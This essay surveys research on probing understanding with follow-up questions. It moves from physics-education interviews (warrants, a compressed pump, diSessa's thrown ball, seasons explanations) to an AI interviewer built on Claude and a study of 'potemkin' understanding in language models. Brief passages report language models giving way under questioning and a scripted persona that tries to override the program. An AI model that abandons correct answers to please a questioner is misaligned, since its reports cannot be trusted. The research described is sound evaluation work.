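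People usually leave their warrants unspoken. In *Analyzing Problem Solving Using Math in Physics*, Bing and Redish (2009) found that physics students state them most openly when they disagree. The two researchers collected about 150 hours of video of students beyond the first year, over half of it from groups doing homework together. They selected about 50 episodes that contained a lot of argument and sorted the reasons the students gave into four kinds. The replies about the pump below are invented.

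| Kind of warrant | What the student relies on | A reply about the pump | A useful next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Following the steps correctly gives a result one can trust | "TV to the two-fifths is constant, so it comes out at 396 K." | When can you use that formula? |
| Physical mapping | The mathematics fits what happens in the physical situation | "I'm putting energy in with the piston and it has no time to get out." | What if it did have time? |
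| Authority | A trustworthy source or an accepted rule | "That's the first law." | How does the first law apply here? |
| Mathematical consistency | A similarity or logical link to other mathematics | "It's like the work-energy theorem, with internal energy in place of kinetic energy." | Where does the comparison break down? |

Citing the first law by name counts as an appeal to authority here, even though it is the right law. A listener might mistake it for the most principled of the four replies. The reply is more than a citation once the student can say which energy goes where.

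None of the four kinds of warrant is better than the others, and the interviewer cannot tell from the kind of warrant whether an answer is right. One of Bing and Redish's groups had to calculate the work that an asteroid's gravity does on a rocket along two routes between the same points. One student thought that the longer route must involve more work. Another said, correctly, that "work is path independent". When the first asked how, the second replied "by definition", and a third added that somebody had apparently proved it before them. Their computer gave 0.47 for the direct route and 0.618 for the longer one, which the first student took as confirmation. But the group had left out the angle between the force and the path along the longer route, and including it gives 0.47 for both. The first student had supported a wrong answer with a physical picture and a calculation, while the second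 had only a slogan. Nobody asked when the slogan applies, although it holds for gravity and fails for friction.

A student who first appeals to authority may only be giving the answer they think the interviewer wants. Bing and Redish describe a student, Sarah, who was asked in an interview why Styrofoam is an insulator and said that she had memorised it. When the interviewer invited her to give any explanation she could, she began to talk about electrons that are torn from their atoms and are then free to move. Her account was much like David's mistaken one, but it gave the interviewer something to examine. So it makes sense to ask again in different words before deciding that a student can't explain a rule they have quoted.

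Sorting replies in this way is somewhat subjective. When a second researcher applied the scheme to a new transcript, the two codings agreed 70% of the time, and 80% after discussion. Students also mix the kinds freely, and Bing and Redish regard moving easily between them as a likely sign of expertise. An interviewer can use the labels to choose the next question, but would be unwise to call someone "an authority reasoner" based on a few replies.

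### Further probes and their weaknesses

After hearing the warrant, the interviewer can check whether the student knows its conditions. For the pump, the interviewer can ask what the student thinks the insulation or the speed of the stroke does. Leinonen and colleagues give examples from their interviews, such as asking what thermal insulation means and whether the outer surface of the cylinder changes temperature during the process. The second question is cleverer because it doesn't mention heat, and a student who can define insulation but expects the outside of a perfectly insulated cylinder to warm up has not connected the definition with the apparatus. However, questions about conditions reveal which features matter. A student who had not thought about heat may start to when the interviewer says "insulation". Asking "What are you assuming about the pump?" reveals less, but the student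 may answer with a list of textbook phrases.

Asking when the result would fail requires the student to supply more of the answer. A student can't answer "Could you push the piston in without the air getting hotter?" by choosing among hotter, cooler and no change, and has to find a way of getting the energy out, perhaps by pushing slowly in a cold room. *The First Law of Thermodynamics (Exercise)*, a set of textbook questions from LibreTexts, tests the same point in reverse with a question about why a process is unlikely to keep a constant temperature unless it is very slow. A good answer to either question is strong evidence of understanding, but failing to answer is only weak evidence against it, because people who understand a law may still be slow to think of an exception. Some of them could easily answer if the interviewer described a cylinder in a water bath and asked what would happen.

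Changing the case helps separate a principle from a plausible guess. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and measures its depth by the number and variety of such questions a person can answer. Variety matters because a student may know a particular case by heart. For example, the common classroom phrase "Slow means isothermal, and isothermal means constant temperature" may be enough to answer the water bath question, but it doesn't help with a piston that goes in quickly and then stops. A wrong answer to a changed case can also come from misreading it, so the interviewer should first check that the student knows what is happening to the piston and the walls. Each case may also give hints about the next, which a questioner can avoid with a language model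 by presenting each case in a new conversation.

The interviewer can also change something that should not affect the answer. Suppose the pump is twice as long and holds twice as much air at the same temperature and pressure, and someone again halves the volume quickly. The work doubles, but so does the amount of air to be heated, so the temperature still rises to 396 K. A student who expects twice the rise has accounted for the extra work but not the extra air. A student who assumes that no change matters will also answer correctly, so the interviewer needs to mix this question with others where the answer does change. The interviewer also has to be certain that the change is irrelevant. Replacing the air with helium, for example, still leads to warming, but the final temperature is about 476 K. Miranda (2012), in *Adiabatic reversible compression*, traces the exponent in the formula to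 the number of ways molecules can hold energy. Air molecules can rotate as well as move along, while helium atoms, in this model, can only move along, so the same compression raises the temperature of helium more.

Technical vocabulary sometimes hides whether a student understands, so the interviewer can ask for the explanation in plain words, without "pressure", "energy" or the name of any law. A good answer might be that the air molecules hit an approaching piston and bounce off faster than they arrived, like a ball off a moving bat. A molecule travelling at 500 metres per second that meets a piston advancing at 1 metre per second rebounds at 502, and it will hit the piston many more times before the stroke ends. Bellan, in *A microscopic, mechanical derivation for the adiabatic gas relation*, derives the relation between pressure and volume from a particle bouncing between a fixed wall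 and a moving one. The same picture explains why pulling the piston out cools the air, since molecules rebound more slowly from a wall that is moving away.

Plain words also make it easiest to invent a story. "The molecules get squashed together and rub" sounds like a molecular explanation and contains no jargon. Loverude and colleagues suspected that misread molecular models interfere with understanding gases at the macroscopic scale. A student who can apply the first law to every case in the table but has never thought about molecules hitting a piston still understands why the air heats up. The interviewer should ask for plain words and let the student decide whether to mention molecules.

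If a student has made two contradictory claims, the interviewer can repeat them and ask how both can be true. For example, a student may have said that more pressure always means a higher temperature, and also that the air in a water bath stays at the temperature of the water. Leinonen and colleagues found that students had trouble noticing inconsistencies in their own reasoning, both in interviews and on paper, so an interviewer cannot rely on them to bring up the conflict. The reply may show which claim the student holds more firmly. But the question also reveals that the interviewer has noticed a problem, and the student may drop whichever claim the interviewer seems to doubt. Neutral wording reduces that risk but cannot remove it. Students can also reconcile two claims without finding out what was wrong with either, as the group with the competing gas laws did in Hernández and colleagues'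 study, even though it resolved the conflict unaided and in the right direction.

### Asking for the steps

An interviewer can also ask for a step-by-step explanation of how the warming happens. Such requests affect how well people think they understand something. In a series of experiments, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) first taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski reports that they rated their original understanding again after each of these stages, that the ratings fell strongly, and that many participants were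 surprised by how little they knew. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and of procedures and stories. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

Keil suggests several reasons people overestimate how well they understand a device. They may mistake what they can see when looking at it for what they know without looking, and knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. They also rarely have to give full explanations, so they have little experience of failing to. It therefore makes sense to ask someone who feels sure about the pump to explain it from the piston's first movement to the change on the thermometer.

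A drop in someone's rating of their own understanding doesn't show where the gap is, however. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of several things, explain one of them, and then rate them all again. The explanation had to "state precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". In all three experiments, ratings also fell for things people had not tried to explain. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, participants reported knowing less about how snow forms. A student who becomes less confident about the pump may have found a gap in their physics, or may just feel less knowledgeable in general. The ratings are also only opinions, and someone can lower theirs after giving a good explanation.

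The request also needs careful wording. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its parts produce the result. "What happens inside the pump between pushing the piston and the air getting warm?" is less likely to be read as a question about how to operate the pump.

For gases, insisting on a step-by-step explanation could push even a good student towards the pressure rule. Meli, Koliopoulos and colleagues found in *Upper secondary school students’ understanding of adiabatic compression* that most 16- and 17-year-olds disregarded the first law and explained the warming as a chain of causes. "The volume falls, so the pressure rises, so the temperature rises" has that form, but in the real pump the pressure and temperature rise together as the piston moves. It is safer to ask where the energy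 comes from and where it goes.

### A complete set of questions for the pump

Few interviews have room for all these probes. Groth and colleagues review research in which some teachers overwhelmed children with follow-ups or gave them too little time to think. Seven questions are probably near the limit for one small piece of physics. It makes sense to start with the most open question and save those that mention heat or water for later, because they contain clues.

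The invented replies below come from three people who all first answered that the air gets hotter. One reasons from the first law, one relies on the pressure rule, and one, like the exam student described earlier, copies a worked solution in which Q was zero.

| Question | Reasoning from the first law | Relying on the pressure rule | Reciting the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What guarantees that the air gets hotter? | "Pushing the piston does work on the air, and it's too quick for much heat to get out. So the air keeps the energy." | "The pressure goes up, and PV = nRT, so the temperature has to go up." | "ΔU equals Q plus W. Q is zero, so U goes up." |
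| What has to be true of the pump for that to work? | "Heat can't leak out as fast as I'm putting work in." | "It has to be sealed, or the pressure won't build up." | "It has to be adiabatic." |
| Could you push the piston in without heating the air? | "Yes, if I went slowly and let the heat out as I went." | "Only if the pressure stayed the same. Maybe with a leak." | "No. You're always doing work on it." |
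| What if you push it in quickly and hold it there for ten minutes? | "It cools back down. I've stopped doing work and the heat leaks out." | "It stays hot, because it's still under pressure." | "It stays hot. W is zero now and Q is zero, so nothing changes." |
| What if you push it in slowly, with thin metal walls and a big tank of water around it? | "It stays at the temperature of the water. The pressure still goes up." | "It gets hotter, maybe not as much if you go slowly." | "It gets hotter. You're still doing work." |
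| What if the pump is twice as long, with twice as much air, and you halve the volume quickly? | "The same rise. Twice the work, but twice the air." | "The same rise, because the pressure goes up by the same amount." | "Twice the rise, because W is twice as big." |
| How would you explain it without any technical words? | "The piston is coming at the air and knocks it back faster." | "The air gets squashed, and squashed things heat up." | "The inside energy goes up because nothing is exchanged." |

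The third person is the hardest to catch. The first reply in that column uses the right law and gives a correct derivation, and "adiabatic", meaning that no heat enters or leaves, is the right condition. An examiner could give both full credit on a written exam. The error appears only once heat can escape. This person also gets the question about the longer pump wrong, though the pressure rule gives the right answer there.

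Real replies will be less tidy. The person relying on pressure has already begun protecting the rule with "maybe not as much if you go slowly", and might next say that a very slow push would not heat the air at all. That could be the start of the right idea, that heat escapes as the piston moves, or a second rule, that slow things do not get hot. To find out, the interviewer can keep the slow push but wrap the pump in perfect insulation. The first law then predicts the full rise to 396 K, however long the push takes.

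## Asking without giving the answer away

A follow-up question can change what a student thinks as well as reveal it. diSessa interviewed an undergraduate he calls J about a ball thrown straight up. She correctly said that once the ball leaves the hand, gravity is the only force on it, so it slows down, stops and comes back. He then asked her what happens at the top. J tried an explanation involving air resistance, dropped it, and settled on an upward force from the throw that fades as the ball rises and balances gravity at the top.

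The second account is wrong. If the forces on the ball balanced at the top, where it has stopped, it would stay there. Gravity acts on it throughout its flight, changing its velocity by 9.8 metres per second every second, even at the instant when its velocity is zero.

The question contained nothing false and didn't mention a second force. But diSessa knew from earlier interviews that students tend to take stillness as a sign of balance, and he drew J's attention to the top of the throw because he expected she might change her account. This raises the question of whether J already believed in the upward force or he led her to invent it.

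### Three criticisms of clinical interviews

One complaint about clinical interviews is that the setting is artificial. People can behave strangely in a bare room with a stranger, and may look incompetent only because they lack their usual surroundings and support. diSessa replies that the interview grows out of something people already do when they puzzle together over questions such as why beer fizzes when you open the bottle. He calls this mutual inquiry. It depends on his Primary Constraint, that each question must seem to the interviewee like one they might have asked themselves, or one that somebody with no hidden motive might ask.

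At first J was afraid of being quizzed, and she soon asked, "do you tell us if we're right or not?" When diSessa didn't tell her, she decided from the look on his face that she was right. She was wrong, and he thinks she mistook ordinary signs of listening for approval. He counted the remarks either of them made about the interview itself rather than the physics. There were 80 in the first session, 85 in the second and 2 in the third, by which time J was concentrating on the problems.

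This shows that an interview can become a natural conversation, but J needed two sessions, and many interviews end sooner. diSessa also says he defends only successful interviews. He sometimes dismisses people who never find the discussions sensible, and an attempt at similar interviews outside the United States seemed to fail because the participants kept treating them as questions about schoolwork. His reply is therefore a weaker defense of interviews about the first law or the two pucks, where the questions have right answers and the students know it.

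Another complaint is that interviewers lead people to say things, whether by pressure or by subtle encouragement. Even repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. diSessa proposes four checks:

- whether the interviewee shows conviction and does their own thinking;
- whether the interviewer gave away enough information to have supplied the idea;
- whether the interviewee always reacts to a challenge in the same way;
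- whether the same idea turns up on other occasions, under different kinds of questioning.

J does well on all four. Her reasoning about the ball was long and contained far more than a short question could have supplied. When diSessa asked how the upward force could balance gravity if that force had died out, she defended her explanation. When he suggested, correctly, that moving things just keep moving, she told him "That wouldn't fly well." But she gave way easily on another problem, about equal weights hanging from a pulley. She had said that if a little weight were added to one side, that side would sink a short way and stop. When diSessa asked why it would stop, she decided that it wouldn't, because her first answer "didn't make any sense".

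The second check is much weaker when the student only has to choose from a short list. As diSessa notes, the classroom studies that found teachers steering their students involved this kind of choice. A teacher can move a student from "hotter" to "no change" just by raising an eyebrow, but nobody could convey J's theory of the ball that way.

diSessa accepts that he did, in a sense, seduce J into her second account by directing her attention to the top of the throw. His remedy is to treat that account as a response to that question. Neither the first answer nor the last has a special claim to be how she thinks.

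Critics also doubt that an interview can reveal lasting knowledge, since people may put an answer together for one situation and never use it again. diSessa replies that researchers who credit someone with an idea must also say when the person will use it, and then check. Other researchers had described accounts like J's second one as an intuitive theory of motion, in which a throw puts a force into the ball that gradually runs out. But J kept switching between one force and two for the rest of the interviews, and explained the throw faultlessly while using a computer simulation. That theory doesn't explain the switches. A better explanation is that she looked for balanced forces whenever something seemed to be at rest, as she also did in problems that had nothing to do with throwing.

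diSessa had about seven hours of conversation from which to work that out. By his own account, a single answer contains no information about how widely a person uses an idea, so the reply does little for a ten-minute interview. Even after seven hours, and after diSessa had told her the correct physics, J said that she could now explain the throw "in the right way" but didn't think she understood it any differently.

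### Explanations put together on the spot

J's change of mind was not unusual. Sherin, Krakowski and Lee (2012) studied 54 interviews with children aged about 12 to 14, and argued in *Some Assembly Required* that students often build their explanations while they talk. The interviewers asked why it is warmer in summer and colder in winter. The main reason is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year and gets more direct sunlight for longer each day.

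A student called Leslie began with daylight saving time and said that summer is warmer because we have more daylight. That is part of the correct explanation. She then mentioned the "circulation of the earth" and its axis without connecting them to anything. Next, she said that India is near the equator and always hot. She started to say that it gets colder as you go north because there is less sun, but changed her mind mid-sentence and blamed the snow and ice instead.

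*Conceptual Dynamics in Clinical Interviews*, a shorter paper by Sherin, Lee and Krakowski on the same interview, explains where the correction came from. Leslie seems to have remembered photographs of a snowy landscape in bright sunshine and concluded that cold places can have plenty of sun. She later settled on yet another explanation, in which the side of the Earth facing the Sun has summer and the other side has winter. Since the Earth turns once a day, this would bring a summer and a winter every 24 hours.

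Sherin and colleagues describe this process as choosing from a store of small pieces of knowledge, which may last for years, and fitting some of them into a temporary explanation that may last only until the next question. Kelly, another student, first said that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and drew its orbit. The interviewer asked her to mark where "we" are in each season, and she put the winter mark on the far edge of the Earth. When asked why, she explained that our side faces away from the Sun in winter. Edgar first explained the seasons by which side of the Earth faces the Sun, but switched to distance after questions about how else the Earth moves and where it would be in winter.

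Few other researchers had reported the explanation based on the two sides, and Sherin and colleagues suspect that their requests for drawings helped make it common. They describe a similar but larger dispute over young children's ideas of the Earth. In 1992 Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer reported that most children they interviewed seemed to have a consistent picture, such as a flat disc or a hollow ball with people living inside. Later researchers had children choose between set answers or models, and got answers that were more accurate but less consistent. Researchers on both sides of the dispute then compared the methods directly and confirmed that the difference came from how the children were questioned.

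Students also differ in how they respond to a challenge. Jill and Angela both explained the seasons by Earth's distance from the sun, and the interviewers told each of them that Australia has winter during the northern summer. Jill had never heard this and kept her explanation, suggesting that Australia just has "weird seasons". Angela had been due to travel there and already knew it would be winter. She saw the problem at once and gave up her explanation, though she couldn't find another. An interviewer who counted only whether each student stood firm would rate Jill above Angela, even though Angela responded more sensibly to the evidence.

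Researchers at Kansas State University found the same kind of improvisation when they went back over interviews from five projects. *A Framework for the Dynamics of Student Reasoning in an Interview* (Itza-Ortiz, Allbaugh and colleagues, 2004) traces it by sorting a transcript into four elements. External inputs are the questions, hints and equipment the interviewer provides. Tools are the facts, rules and experiences the student draws on. The workbench is the reasoning that combines them, and the last element is the answer.

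In one of their examples, the interviewer asked how bright two bulbs in parallel would be, compared with a single bulb on the same battery. The student predicted that they would be dimmer because they had to share the energy. The interviewer then completed the circuit, and the student saw that the two bulbs were just as bright as the single one. Asked why, the student said there was "constant energy going to each". The interviewer had just supplied the key fact, and the student's new reason did little more than restate it. It left out that each bulb has the battery's full voltage across it, and that the battery delivers twice the current it would to a single bulb. Anyone who heard only the end of this exchange might still think that the student understood parallel circuits.

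Sorting a transcript in this way takes some judgement. When pairs of researchers who had not collected the data coded the same passages, they agreed 81% of the time on a detailed analysis and 67% on a coarser one. Sorting may also fail to settle on a single answer. When the researchers asked one student how many gears a bicycle had, the student said three if using reason and ten if guessing.

Interviewers also steer students by choosing what to follow up. In *The challenge of listening*, Scherr and Wittmann re-examined Wittmann's interview with Sarah, the student who had memorised that Styrofoam is an insulator. Of the 14 early prompts they could classify, 12 asked about the physical mechanism of current. When Sarah said she didn't know exactly what happens in a resistor and also mentioned oscillating electrons, Wittmann asked about the electrons. She soon told him that she was "just making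 it up as we go along!" A reader who saw only her statements about electrons could easily mistake them for settled beliefs.

Yet saying as little as possible would not have solved the problem. Wittmann and Scherr report in *Epistemology mediating conceptual knowledge* that Sarah's focus on memorised facts at first hid how she reasoned about current, and that they learned more once she began to construct explanations. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Physics Education Research*, this change came after some suggestions from the interviewer. Her early answers were thin partly because of what she thought the interview was for.

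A poor second answer may come from a student who knows the principle but hasn't yet applied it. Suppose a student says that pushing the piston does work on the air, then predicts that air in the water bath will get hotter. The student may not know that energy can leave as heat, or may be thinking about the piston and not yet about the water. The interviewer can ask what the student was picturing, then return to the point later with a different case. If the student makes the same mistake in other cases where heat can escape, a gap in the student's knowledge of physics becomes the more likely explanation. Recording the exact question that came before each change of mind also helps.

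### An automated interviewer

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) describes an attempt to make a language model withhold judgement, which is hard even for people. Cho works at a community college in New York State that has two full-time physics teachers, too few to interview every student. The program, built on Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, spends about six minutes asking a student about Newton's three laws of motion. It doesn't teach, hint or correct, and it gives no results until the end.

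For each law, the student must first commit to a prediction, such as yes or no, and then explain it in everyday words. Cho found that without a commitment, students in the simulations could list possibilities and leave nothing to test. If an explanation looks like a textbook's, the program asks for it again without physics terms. It does this at most twice in a conversation and never accuses the student.

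Whenever a student commits to an answer, right or wrong, the program then asks a follow-up question that quotes the student's exact words and changes the case. It doesn't paraphrase, because a paraphrase can improve on what the student said. If a student says that a moving object "still has push in it" and the program replies that it "retains momentum", the program hides a mistaken idea behind the correct term and hints that the idea was worth rewording.

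The program follows a correct and complete answer with a Hold probe, which tests whether the student keeps the idea when one thing changes. A student who handles it well gets a harder one. After a wrong or incomplete answer, the program uses a conflict probe, an everyday observation that the student's rule can't explain. If two of the student's statements contradict each other, the program quotes both and asks which to keep. It allows at most two probes and one such question for each law, partly because a long interrogation would itself suggest that something was wrong.

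The program records whether the first answer was correct and whether the student later changed it:

| First answer | Student keeps it | Student changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Held | Caved |
| Wrong | Misconception survived | Self-corrected |

An ordinary quiz would record only the row. Cho is mainly interested in the "caved" students, who give up a correct idea although nobody has offered them a rival one. The absence of a rival idea distinguishes the Hold probe from Piaget's counter-suggestion. Cho thinks the simplest reading of a cave is that the student's reasoning failed to carry over to the next case. J's change of mind about the ball would probably count as a cave, but diSessa thought that his question had brought out another of her ideas and that she went on using both.

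### The passenger on the bus

Cho illustrates the method with two simulated students. The program asks them to imagine standing, without holding on to anything, on a bus moving at a steady speed along a straight, flat road. It then asks whether anything is pushing them forward to keep them moving with the bus. Both correctly say no. They are already moving at the speed of the bus, and the floor only holds them up.

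In the Hold probe, the floor then becomes as slippery as ice while the bus keeps its steady speed. Students say whether the passenger drifts towards the back, drifts towards the front or stays put, and what the floor is doing. One student says the passenger stays put, for the same reason as before. The other expects the passenger to slide towards the back, and concludes that the floor's grip must have been pulling the passenger along all the time.

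The first student goes on to the harder case, in which the driver speeds up. The student correctly says that the passenger would end up towards the back, though nothing pushes them that way, because they keep their old speed while the bus gains speed beneath them.

The program gives the second student a conflict probe. It points out that on a real bus at a steady speed you can stand upright, even on one foot, then asks which way you would tip if the floor were dragging your shoes forward, and why you don't feel it. The student says backwards, but suggests that the push may be too small to notice. When the program quotes the two conflicting statements, the student chooses the dragging floor and says, "The slippery floor thing convinced me." The program records that the first student kept to their answer and the second gave in.

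The slippery floor is a clever change because at a steady speed the floor exerts no forward or backward force on the passenger, so taking away its grip should make no difference. But the change doesn't fit Cho's own rules, under which a probe should change only the mass, push, time, distance or speed and should not add friction. The rules also list "ice under the bus" among the probes that failed. One could argue that the slippery floor removes friction instead of adding it, and that it is inside the bus, but friction is still not on the list of permitted changes.

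Cho notes that a student who gives up an idea after a change that introduces new physics may be responding reasonably. Neither student had mentioned grip until the program introduced it, and most people's experience of ice is that they slide on it. So the second student's change of mind may reflect ideas about ice as much as understanding of the first law of motion. Doubling the steady speed of the bus would have followed the rule. The correct answer would still be that nothing pushes the passenger forward, while a student who believed that motion needs a push would probably say that a bigger one was needed.

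The two conversations also ran on different builds of the program, although the Hold probe was the same in both. Cho presents them as illustrations, not as a controlled comparison.

### Hiding whether the answer was right

If the program replied "Nice reasoning!" to correct answers and "Thanks." to wrong ones, students would soon know which answers were right. Cho calls this evaluation leakage. Students who know an answer is right have no reason to abandon it, so the program could not find out whether they would have kept it without that knowledge. J looked for such cues in diSessa's face. Students can also find them in the length and warmth of a program's replies, in how quickly it moves on, and in whether it restates their ideas in better physics.

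Cho first gave the model a list of praise phrases it must never use, and the model praised more. Cho suggests this was probably because the list showed the model the tone it was supposed to avoid. A worked example about two buses in outer space had a similar effect. Cho had included it only to show how to construct a probe, but outer space began to come up in unrelated conversations.

Cho replaced the list with a small set of permitted opening phrases and the principle that the reply to a correct answer must be indistinguishable from the reply to a wrong one. To test this, Cho ran eight conversations designed to draw praise, and none of the program's 16 replies contained any. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a program that randomly included praise in one of every six replies would still produce 16 without praise about one time in twenty.

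Replies without praise can also give the answer away. A stricter test would show people the replies without the students' answers and have them guess which replies followed a correct answer. If the replies were interchangeable, the guessers would be right only about half the time. The probes themselves might provide a clue, because a conflict probe includes an observation that counts against the student's idea and a Hold probe does not. A student who had used the program before might learn to recognise the difference.

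### Results with scripted students

Cho developed the program through eight versions in just over a week, with more than 40 test conversations. The students in them were personas, characters that a language model played from a script. For each law, a correct idea that survives the Hold probe earns 2 points. A cave earns 1, and so does a correct answer that comes only after a probe or rests only on a formula. A misconception that remains at the end earns 0, unless the student caved into it. Students can also earn one bonus point per law by passing the harder probe or by correcting themselves in direct response to a conflict probe. These were the typical results for the last two versions:

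| Scripted student | Score out of 6 | Bonus out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, uses own words | 6 | 3 |
| Anxious, corrects own mistakes | 4–5 | 3 |
| One answer right, one corrected, one caved | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong at first, then reasons to the right answer | 3 | 3 |
| Gives only formulas and jargon | 3 | 0 |
| Commits only when pressed to bet | 3 | 1 |
| Right at first, then caves | 3 | 0 |
| Pastes answers from a chatbot or textbook | 0–1, but 3 in two runs | 0 |
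| Holds misconceptions and tries to override the program | 0 | 0 |

The student who caved would beat the one who reasoned to the right answer on a quiz that marked only first answers. Cho's program gives them the same points, and the student who reasoned also earns the full bonus. The persona that pasted answers scored 4 with a bonus point on an early version, before Cho added conflict probes. Its scores later fell because the program asked it to restate its answers in its own words and then questioned those. The scoring is not entirely reliable, since the student who had to be pressed to bet should have scored 2 with no bonus under Cho's rules.

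These results show that the program can usually tell apart the characters Cho designed. No real students have used it, so the results don't show how well it would work with them. Cho wrote both the personas and the rules for scoring them, and the same family of models played the students and the interviewer. A persona scripted to give way under questioning will do so, and because language models tend to give way anyway, even unscripted simulations would be a poor guide to how often people do. Cho acknowledges these limits and adds that nobody has compared the scores with an established physics test or an instructor's reading of the conversations.

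Some faults also remained through every revision. The program sometimes asks too many questions, misquotes the student, offers sympathy, or makes up a follow-up question that hints at the answer. Cho doubts that better instructions to the model will remove all these faults, and suggests enforcing the rules with ordinary code that checks each reply before the student sees it. For now, Cho recommends against using the scores for grades.

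Cho plans a trial in which students use the program before and after lessons on Newton's laws, with a different setting each time. Real students might change their answers just because someone questioned them, which Cho acknowledges is untested. One way to check would be to quote some students' answers back to them and repeat the question without changing the case. If these students abandoned correct answers as often as those given a new case, the new case could not be the reason.

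## How a language model differs from a student being interviewed

Seven questions about a pump can be enough for a student because students get the pump wrong in only a few ways. They trust pressure, crowding or friction, and each idea fails in a case that the interviewer can choose in advance. Anyone who puts the same questions to a language model is relying on an argument like this one:

1. A few well-chosen questions are enough to test a person, because people misunderstand things in few and structured ways.
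2. Language models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.
3. So the same few questions are enough to test a language model.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Decades of interviews support the first premise, at least for topics as well studied as the pucks. The second is a guess about machines that learn very differently from students, and researchers have started to test it.

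### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the argument into mathematical form. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible examples of one. An interpretation of the concept is a function

$$f : X \to \{0, 1\},$$

where 1 means that the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 that it is not. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, including the wrong ones. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, has a wrong interpretation and will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

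A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept. The set of keystone questions can be small only because F_h is small. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 patterns of answers. If people give only the correct pattern or one of three wrong ones, the examiner needs at most three questions to rule out the wrong ones. If all 1,024 patterns can occur, the examiner has to ask all ten.

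Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on every question in a keystone set but differs from f\* elsewhere. Each text on which they differ is called a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. A weaker condition is enough, namely that every interpretation a model can have is also one that a person can have.

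Suppose every student who goes wrong about the pump relies on pressure, crowding or friction. The slow push in a water bath and the quick pull outwards form a keystone set, because together they expose all three ideas. A student who gets both right must be using the first law, and will also know that an insulated ideal gas spreading into an empty chamber stays at the same temperature. A model might get both right and then say that the spreading gas cools. None of these students would give that combination of answers, and an interviewer who stopped after the first two questions would miss the model's mistake.

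### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases. The researchers used a definition as the keystone because they reasoned that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They marked all 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

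They then gave the models three kinds of task. In classification, a model had to label an example as an instance of the concept or not. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples, and the psychological examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In generation, the model had to produce an instance that met given constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a dominant strategy. In editing, the model had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

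The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled that share so that random guessing, which is wrong half the time, would give a rate of 1. They did not double the other two rates.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
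| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The averages combine very uneven results. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the editing average mostly reflects answers about payoff tables.

In one of the failures, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they don't. A person who had misunderstood the rhyme scheme might put the rhyme in the wrong line, and a person with a poor ear might think that "soft" rhymes with "out", but neither would give all three of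 GPT-4o's answers.

Asking for one definition may have been too weak a test. The researchers simulated a stricter one, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to be credited with the concept. The models' results on ten further questions improved only modestly.

### Models that mark their own answers

A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, as the 5-8-5 poet does. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for true and false examples of each concept, then showed each example to the same model in a separate query and asked whether it was a true one. A model with a consistent mistake would agree with itself. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, less than 2%. (The paper gives these as 0.64 and 0.03, doubled as before.)

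The second procedure needs no human markers. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. If the model answers correctly, it must write and answer five more questions that depend on the same concept. The model then marks each answer in a new query.

In one example, Claude correctly said that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that they were third cousins. This was correct, because the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people. But Claude then marked its own answer wrong.

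A model that marked everything correct would never contradict itself, so the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answer and mark the altered version. Marking everything correct would be wrong for half of this mixed set. Overall, the models' marks differed from the expected marks about 31% of the time, a doubled rate of 0.62.

The researchers call this a lower bound. If the marker rejects an answer, either the answer or the mark is wrong, and either way the same model made the mistake. If the marker accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake. The argument is sound as long as every rejection reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. But the instructions were to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so a strict marker that understood the concept could still reject a right answer over an imprecise sentence.

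### Would people do better?

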